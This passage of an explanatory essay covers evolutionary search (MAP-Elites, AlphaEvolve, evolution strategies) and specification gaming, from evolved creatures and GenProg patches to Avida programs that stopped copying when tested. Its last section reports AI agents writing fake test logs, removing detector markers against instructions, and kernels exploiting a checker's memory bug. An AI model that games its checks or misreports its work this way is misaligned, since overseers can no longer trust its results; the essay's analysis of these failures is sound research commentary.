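Joel Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search as a solution. It scores a robot by how far its final position is from the nearest positions that other robots have reached, regardless of how close it is to the exit. Once many robots have ended up in the blocked corridor, another robot that ends there scores low, so the search spreads to the rest of the maze. In their experiments, novelty search often found the way out of deceptive mazes when rewarding closeness to the exit did not. Novelty alone is less useful where there are endless ways to be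 new. If the maze had no outer wall, for example, robots could keep scoring well by wandering further into empty space.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, rewards quality as well as variety. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into cells. The algorithm repeatedly mutates a stored candidate, measures the result and puts it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate. A tall, heavy robot therefore doesn't have to outscore a short, light one to be kept. The user ends up with a collection of good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one.

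Variety is particularly useful in AI safety testing. A search for the most effective way to make a chatbot misbehave could produce hundreds of versions of one trick. Dong and colleagues report that researchers have used searches like MAP-Elites to find prompts that cause different kinds of failure, which shows developers more problems to fix.

### When gradient descent is better

Engineers train nearly all large neural networks by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's error, then change all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates these effects in one backward pass through the network. According to Salimans and colleagues, doing without backpropagation saves about two-thirds of the computation per episode, so the backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as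 running the network. That is very little computation for information about billions of parameters, whereas an evolutionary algorithm typically gets one number from each trial.

| | Gradient descent | Evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| What the method needs | An error or score that changes smoothly with the parameters, and a way to calculate its slope | A way to score each candidate |
| What each trial provides | A direction of improvement for every parameter | A score, or a few scores |
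| More parameters | Copes well, even with billions | Often needs many more trials |
| More computers | Usually has to share large gradients between them | Can score candidates separately and share very little |
| Typical uses | Training neural networks on large datasets | Programs, designs and choices that have no useful slope |

More parameters do not necessarily make a problem harder, however. Salimans and colleagues describe doubling the number of parameters in a simple model by entering every input twice. The problem is no harder, and evolution strategies solve it just as quickly with suitable settings. In practice, the researchers got slightly better results with larger networks.

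Evolution strategies also have an advantage in long tasks. A standard reinforcement learning method varies individual actions and estimates how much each one contributed to the final reward. The noise in its estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. An evolution strategy varies the parameters once per attempt and scores the attempt as a whole, so its estimate doesn't get noisier as the number of actions grows. This makes it attractive when actions have delayed effects and nobody has a good way to judge progress in between.

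Gradient descent is the natural choice for training a language model because predicting the next word gives a useful slope for every parameter. Researchers have recently tried evolution strategies for later stages of training. There is no slope to show which line of code to rewrite, so a search for better programs has to propose changes and test them.

### Language models as a source of mutations

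Random mutations usually break ordinary code, as Ray recognised when he designed Tierra. Genetic programming avoids many broken programs, but someone has to design its mutations by hand. A language model trained on code written by people can propose changes that a programmer might make.

In an early demonstration, *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI used a model trained on changes that programmers had made to real code to modify Python programs that designed simulated walking robots. An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites kept the best robot of each kind.

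In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which evolved short functions to solve mathematical problems. One was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, compared with a previous best of 496.

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch evolved functions of up to 10 or 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the system needs only thousands of samples from a language model, where FunSearch used millions. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but AlphaEvolve does better as its models improve. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who is otherwise fairly sceptical of the system, calls the fall in the number of samples "remarkable and unexpected" in *Some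 comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025).

### AlphaEvolve step by step

The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. **Stored programs.** A database holds earlier programs and their scores. The system picks one to improve and a few others as inspiration. The database borrows from MAP-Elites and from "island" methods, in which separate populations evolve side by side, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other approach.
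2. **Prompt.** The system puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model, with instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. **Proposed edit.** The model returns passages of code to find and new code to replace them. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas occasionally.
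4. **Automatic scoring.** The system runs the new program and scores it. It can start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents.

In an example from the paper, the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%. The model responds with code for a larger network and a different training method.

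For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for an answer rather than state one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain that one slow request to a language model can set off millions of trials that each take little computation. Programs that search widely may do best early in a run, and later ones often specialise in small refinements.

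Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution still contributes anything when a language model produces the mutations. They gave the model the same starting program every time instead of the best programs so far. On both problems they tried, the results were clearly worse for the same amount of computing. Results also got worse on one of the problems when they used only a small language model. So the improvement seems to come from selection as well as from the model's knowledge of code.

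### Results and independent checks

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. They also used it on Google's own software and hardware.

| Task | Result | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Anyone, by working through the published method |
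| Fitting spheres around an equal sphere in 11 dimensions so that all touch it | 593 spheres instead of 592 | Anyone, from the published arrangement |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of computing resources on average | Google |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | 23% faster on average, cutting total training time by 1% | Google |
| Running FlashAttention, a core calculation in language models | 32% faster in the version tested | Google |

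The matrix result attracted the most attention. Matrices are grids of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying them. The ordinary method needs 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use 7. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

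Saving one multiplication matters more for larger matrices, because the method can treat blocks of numbers as if they were single numbers. Using it at five nested levels to multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices cuts the number of multiplications by about 10%, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90. But the method also needs additions. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* counts 1,264 in the original version, compared with 318 in Strassen's, before any attempt to reduce either number.

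Google's claim of the first improvement in 56 years needs some qualification. cp4space (2022), a mathematics blog, describes an older method by Shmuel Winograd that also takes 48 multiplications, and MaplePrimes mentions one from 1970 that takes 46. Both assume that a × b = b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so they don't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote. However, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that someone else had already announced a similar result.

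Davis objected that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method could need 50 to 144 of them. Dumas and colleagues have since answered this by converting the method into one that uses only rational numbers and still takes 48 multiplications. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications and describes variants from 2026 that are more accurate or need fewer operations overall. The discovery is therefore sound, although its practical value is still unclear.

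Davis also complained that Google had published only the mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. Georgiev and colleagues partly addressed this with a report on 67 problems, including failures. The report is not fully independent, since one of its authors also worked on the original paper, and two others, the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, had suggested problems for it. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve usually rediscovered the best known answer, and that experts could probably have matched some of its improvements by other methods. It did best when small changes to a solution produced small changes in the score.

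AlphaEvolve's main advantage was that researchers could use it to try many problems quickly. Preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average, and on one of the easier ones a cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars. For another problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it was correct, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a proof is much better evidence than a high score, because it covers every case and not just the ones AlphaEvolve tested.

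The engineering results are harder to judge from outside the company. Google measured the data-centre saving after putting the new rule into use, which is better evidence than a simulation. Another example, a simplified circuit for an AI chip, is less impressive than it sounds, because Google's ordinary design tools independently produced the same simplification.

### Wider use in 2026

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in December 2025. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists the uses the company considers most important so far. The system improved an error-correcting program for DNA sequencing, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also helped a neural network for planning electricity grids find workable solutions more than 88% of the time, up from 14%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest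 models.

These figures come from Google and its customers, who had an incentive to choose their best examples. They still count against Davis's claim in 2025 that there was little reason to expect AlphaEvolve to be useful for science outside mathematics, but so far most of the examples are improvements to software that scientists use rather than scientific discoveries.

Other groups have built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on anything only Google has. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

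Telling the system what to look for can still take a lot of human work. Georgiev and colleagues needed only hours, but their problems mostly came with a clear mathematical score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards needed to steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. They had to make these constraints explicit because a program can score well by breaking any rule that the fitness function leaves out.

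## Why does evolutionary search find solutions nobody wanted?

An evolutionary algorithm selects candidates only by the score its designers give it, so a candidate can score well without achieving what they intended. Researchers call this specification gaming. Similarly, a school that loses funding when its exam results fall may discourage weaker pupils from taking the exam. The usual statement of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

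Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare evolved loopholes to this law. They asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. A journal published the collection in 2020. The anecdotes fall into four groups: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that candidates exploited, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to living things. Most of the solutions nobody wanted are in the first two groups. Systems built on language models now fail in the same ways.

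### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. To get them to move over land, he scored each one by its average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Height carried no penalty because they began the test already standing, and falling turned it into speed. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before he began to reward movement.

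Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping creatures, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced some real jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that rose about 7 cm off the ground, but also tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times higher. When he watched them, he saw a long pole with a few heavy blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air without a jump. Lehman and colleagues don't say how he closed this loophole.

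GenProg uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. The user supplies a program and a set of tests, and each altered version's fitness is the number of tests it passes. In an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs, GenProg had to repair a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A test that also compared the numbers in the output with those in the input would have rejected this program.

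In another project, researchers limited candidates' processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. In a third program-repair experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores but were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring function gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. This made every score meaningless, though it gave the program no advantage, because its rivals got full marks too. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers in all three cases eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

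### Flaws in the simulator

A fitness function can be sensible and still give false scores if the simulator that supplies its data has a bug. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes for planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted a quick, smooth stop. Software scored highly if it put little mechanical stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot.

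Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. The programs were producing a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded no stress in a landing that would have wrecked a real plane. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the repair, though correcting the force calculation would remove this exploit. The experiment also led to proposals for deliberately using evolution to find software bugs.

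The collection includes several other cases in which a solution depended on a flaw in the set-up.

| Aim | What scored well | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that swim | Twitching small body parts quickly, which built up calculation errors and gave the creature free energy | Sims corrected the simulator |
| Soft robots that move over the ground | Having very few cells, which made the simulator take coarser time steps. The robots sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out | More damping, a larger minimum size and a change to the time steps |
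| Networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Reversing the last response, because food and poison always alternated | Presenting the items in random order |
| Game robots that walk around walls | Wiggling in a way that let them walk up the walls | The developers closed the loophole in the game |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Putting every atom at the same point | Physicists forbade this, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration |

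The physicists who worked on the carbon problem asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and the programmers asked why the physics model had allowed it. Both questions were reasonable, because the physicists had never needed to tell one another that two atoms can't occupy the same place. Experts often leave out the rules they find most obvious, and an evolutionary algorithm has no other source for them.

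### Programs that stopped when tested

Charles Ofria's experiment with Avida looks the most like cheating. He wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand high mutation rates, and to exclude the gains in copying speed that programs get by performing tasks for extra processor time. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

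Copying rates stayed constant at first but later rose. Ofria noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. They appeared not to reproduce in the test, so the system let them live, and they copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because programs had evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task afterwards.

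More testing would have helped only up to a point. A program that performed a task half the time would pass ten independent tests, by not performing it in any of them, only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). But one that performed it a tenth of the time would have about a 35% chance of passing all ten (0.9¹⁰). Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked, probably because it no longer relied on a brief test to predict what a program would do later.

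### Circuits that used the laboratory

Evolutionary search on real hardware has no simulator to exploit, but it can exploit physical properties that the designer may not have considered. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes evolving a circuit on a chip whose connections software can change. He used 100 of the chip's cells and tested every candidate on the chip itself. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time.

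The population contained 50 circuits, each specified by a string of 1,800 bits. The fitness function rewarded a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly. Only 32 cells affected its behaviour, and some of those had no wired path to the output. When Thompson held these cells at a constant value, the circuit performed worse. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

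Thompson's measurements show a less fragile circuit than the one Lehman and colleagues describe, which worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and exploited peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range it was exposed to during evolution. At 43.0°C and 23.5°C, its output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. To investigate how it might behave on another chip, Thompson moved it to a different part of the same one. Its score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

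The circuit did what Thompson wanted, and he had deliberately let it use any physical effect available, so this was not really specification gaming. An engineer would also want the circuit to work in other places, but the fitness function didn't measure this. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips kept at different temperatures.

A later experiment had a clearer loophole. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a steady 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without the capacitors that usually set the timing. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation could not guide the search. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even when that output was just noise.

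Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby PCs and amplified them, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to get a good score. A longer measurement would probably have revealed that these circuits were not stable oscillators.

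Even some of the working oscillators depended on their surroundings. They stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, but worked again if the researchers reloaded the design. In earlier experiments, circuits had failed when the researchers disconnected the oscilloscope used to observe them.

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio. They argue that a simulation could hardly have produced it, because a programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect a circuit. The physical circuits had no such limit, so they could develop a new kind of sensor, but they could also come to depend on a soldering iron.

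### Why loopholes appear so often

Evolutionary algorithms test so many candidates that even a very rare loophole can be almost certain to turn up. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole. The chance that at least one of *n* independent candidates exploits it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is about 9.5% for 1,000 candidates, 63% for 10,000 and 99.995% for 100,000. Thompson's run tested about 250,000 circuits in two or three weeks.

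Selection then spreads the loophole. If candidates with it leave twice as many offspring as the others, and the offspring inherit it, the loophole will spread from one candidate in a population of 1,000 to the majority in ten generations, unless bad luck eliminates the first copy. An evolutionary algorithm compares only scores, so it cannot notice that a loophole misses the point and discard it, as an engineer who found one by accident could.

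Loopholes also tend to appear first when they are easier to reach than the real solution. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits the loophole and one in 10 million achieves the aim, the loophole will appear first about 99.9% of the time. Sims's creatures only had to be tall to fall over, but walking requires coordinated limbs. Common solutions have the same advantage even when all the solutions are legitimate. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots that drove towards a light, and many reached it by spinning instead of steering smoothly, because a very large share of the possible designs produced spinning, while smooth steering required a delicate balance.

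These calculations treat candidates as independent, but in an evolutionary algorithm offspring resemble their parents. A population can therefore find a loophole much sooner if some of its members are already close to one. But it may never find a loophole that requires several changes if none of them raises the score by itself.

Rewarding only the finished result could avoid loopholes, but then the search may have nothing to guide it. Thompson tried scoring circuits only on whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, and this failed. His later measure rewarded small improvements, but its first form also gave a positive score to useless circuits that connected the input straight to the output. The search got stuck on these circuits until he adjusted two constants so that the circuits scored zero. Layzell also had to reward noise to get any oscillators at all. Rewarding partial progress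 helps a search find the solution, but it also creates more ways to score well without reaching it.

### How much of a high score is real?

A score can mislead even if nothing exploits a loophole. Suppose that each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent and normally distributed, with variances σᵥ² for value and σₑ² for error. If a candidate scores *s* points above average, the expected contribution of error is:

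*s* × σₑ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

When the variances are equal, this is *s*/2, so we should expect half of the top candidate's excess score to be real value and half to be error. If the variance of the error is only a quarter of the variance of the value, the expected share of error is a fifth.

Selection still works under these assumptions. If both variances are 1, the highest of 1,000 scores will be about 4.6 points above average, and we should expect 2.3 of those points to be real. This is less than the best true value in the group, which will be about 3.2, but much better than a candidate chosen at random.

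The equal split doesn't require normal distributions. If value and error are independent and have the same distribution, neither is more likely than the other to have contributed more to a given total. If the error has heavier tails than the value, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, the top scores come mostly from error. They mostly reflect real value if the value has the heavier tails.

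A rare loophole acts like a heavy-tailed error because it adds nothing to most scores and a great deal to a few. Suppose it adds 100 points to the score of one candidate in 10,000, regardless of that candidate's true value, and there are no other errors. The table compares the top scorer's expected true value in this case and in the normal case above.

| Candidates tested | Normal error, with the same variance as value | Rare loophole worth 100 points |
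|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

With normal error, testing more candidates always helps. With the loophole, testing 100,000 candidates gives a worse result than testing 100, because the winner is only the best of about ten that hit the loophole. With a million candidates, about 100 hit it, and the best of those is roughly as good as the best of the original 100. This is a simple form of Goodhart's law, since the score is a better guide under light selection than heavy selection.

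Candidates with the loophole may be worse than others, contrary to the assumption in the example. A program that always returns an empty list, for instance, cannot sort anything. Repeated testing won't necessarily expose it, because averaging reduces errors that vary from one measurement to the next, but an empty list passes the same faulty test every time.

### How often does this happen?

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution and that misspecified measures are probably its most common source. But their collection can't show how often experiments go wrong. They asked for surprises and picked what they call the "greatest hits", so uneventful experiments were left out. Loopholes that nobody noticed are missing too, so the collection could also understate the problem. They suggest surveying researchers about how often surprises occur, but this would still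 miss the unnoticed cases.

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches, or code changes, behind this claim, along with patches from two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They ran each patched program on the original tests and compared its output with the correct output, then checked how many of the passing patches really removed the defect.

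| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches giving correct output on the original tests | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Of these, patches equivalent to a single deletion or early exit | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects correctly repaired | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

Only about 1% of GenProg's accepted patches were correct. Most of the others didn't even produce the right output on the tests they had supposedly passed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported finishing normally. The test script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch that damaged PHP could therefore crash the test, and the system counted some of these crashes as passes.

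The patches that did give the right output mostly worked by removing something. Often the only test of a feature was the one that exposed its defect, so a patch could pass by disabling the feature. One defect in libtiff was a faulty safety check. The patches for it removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's computer.

These failures seem to come from selecting patches by weak tests, whatever method proposes the patches. RSRepair searches at random, and its patches had the same faults. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that could do little except remove functionality. It correctly repaired 3 defects, one more than GenProg.

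Better tests did not make GenProg succeed. The researchers corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched badly. It generated 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added tests that exposed those too, it generated no patches. In the anecdotes, by contrast, closing the loopholes led to working programs. One likely reason for GenProg's failure is that the changes it could make rarely included a correct patch. Another system's set of possible patches included correct ones for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches.

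The 1% figure doesn't generalize to evolutionary algorithms as a whole. In most of these cases the faulty program already passed every test but one, so the score gave the search almost no guidance, and the tests were unusually easy to satisfy. By contrast, half of Layzell's runs produced oscillators that reached their target. The audit still shows that wrong solutions can pass for successes in published work for years, and that their rate can be very high when nobody checks the results independently.

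Later researchers worked on this problem. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) distinguishes "plausible" patches, which pass all the tests, from correct ones, and describes several attempts to tell them apart automatically. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), two researchers still checked every passing patch by hand.

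A suspiciously good result can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a signal-routing problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. His team expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution was correct in every possible case because it used the order in which the system applied its rules. In another experiment, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to learn many ways of walking in case it was damaged. They thought it couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but a simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

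### Is "deception" the right word?

Lehman and colleagues describe Ofria's programs as "playing dead" in front of a predator. Biologists use such language without assuming intention. For example, selection can preserve a harmless fly's wasp-like stripes if they lead birds to avoid it. In experiments with small robots, some evolved to approach blue lights because other robots lit up near food. Competing robots then evolved to light up near poison. This is deception in the biologist's sense, because the false signal presumably spread by misleading rivals.

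Ofria's first programs also fit this sense fairly well. They stopped copying in the test because programs that did so gave a false impression and so avoided deletion. The word "deceptive" is more useful if it is reserved for things that behave differently when someone is testing them. Applying it to anything that succeeds by producing a false measurement seems too broad, since that would include a creature that falls over to get a high speed score. By the narrower standard, the programs that recognised the test inputs were deceptive, but the later ones were not, because they behaved equally randomly in the test and outside it.

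Neither kind of program needed a concept of a test. A program that halts on certain inputs needs only an instruction that depends on those inputs, and mutation and selection can produce one. A person who intends to deceive can choose new ways to do it. If Ofria had changed the inputs, a person hiding their abilities might have worked out another trick at once, but the Avida programs needed further mutations and generations of selection.

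So "deception" is misleading if it suggests that the programs had a motive. But Ofria's test would have led him to the same false conclusion about copying rates if they had been trying to fool him.

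## What happens when language models are evolved?

When a language model proposes the mutations in an evolutionary search, more of them work, but the search still keeps whatever scores best. A faulty score can therefore produce unintended results, as it did with Sims's falling creatures. Researchers have evolved language models' weights, their instructions and the software around them. Most of these experiments used a score that people designed, but in one from 2026, agents earned money in a simulated market and disappeared when they went bankrupt.

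### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a hypothetical program called a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code once it could prove that the change was beneficial. Nobody can prove this about most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. The search starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

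1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines the records of its own performance on programming tasks and suggests a new feature.
3. **Make the change.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

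After the search had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller. A smaller gain is expected there because the search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

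Most of the gain seems to be real, however. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although the search had never used that benchmark. When both agents ran on a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The useful changes were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a few words in a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

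The line of descent leading to the best agent dipped in performance twice, much like the Avida lineage that evolved EQU. An archive allows such dips because the search can return to any earlier agent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. In another comparison, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. This suggests the agents became better at modifying agents as well as at solving the test problems.

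Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but a side experiment produced specification gaming. According to Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the system, some agents claimed to have run tests when they had not, and wrote fake logs showing that the tests had passed. The researchers then used the same evolutionary process to reduce this problem, scoring agents with a detector that relied on special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the detector with nothing to check, although the researchers had explicitly instructed it not to remove them. This was similar to the evolved program that deleted the files of correct answers.

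The agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems that leave less of the process fixed, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of all of an agent's descendants. Preventing an agent from accessing the scoring code becomes more important as it gains the ability to edit more of itself.

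### Leaky checkers

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced another evolutionary system, the AI CUDA Engineer. It used language models to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia chips. The company said its kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was really about three times slower.

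Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Apparently the evaluation first ran a correct version and left its answers in memory. A kernel that did little or no work could then be given the same memory for its output, and the checker would find the right answers there. A 150-fold speed-up deserved the same suspicion that Feldt had of his evolved brake controllers because they were too good.

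Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also exploited its checkers. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". It arose partly because a computer can't test a condition at infinitely many points, so a checker often tests only some of them. For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere else. Testing at random points would catch this function, though one with a single very narrow dip might still pass. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable queries to cheap language models.

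Stricter scoring can make a search less effective. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues got better results from a score based on the distances between cylinders, which gives credit for near misses, than from counting the cylinders that touch and ruling out illegal arrangements. Mathematicians can check the final arrangement by other means, so a loophole in the score is more likely to waste computing time than to produce a false theorem.

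### Does evolving the weights reduce gaming?

Evolution strategies make random changes to a network's parameters and move towards the changes that scored well. They can also fine-tune a language model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters this way, using only 30 altered copies of the model at each step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million parameters at most.

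The main test was Countdown, a number puzzle. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for instance, a model can reach the target of 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models tried. They raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 55.1%.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to specification gaming. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to answer concisely, rewarding it only for how closely its answer matched the length of a short correct one. When asked to name a primary colour, a model could therefore score as well with any three characters as with "Red". Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, while those trained with evolution strategies earned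 equally high rewards without doing so.

This is weak evidence for a general claim. GRPO gamed the reward only when the penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour was zero or very small, and a larger penalty is a common precaution. The main comparison includes only eight runs of evolution strategies, four at each of two settings. Even if 31% of such runs gamed the reward, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eight (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

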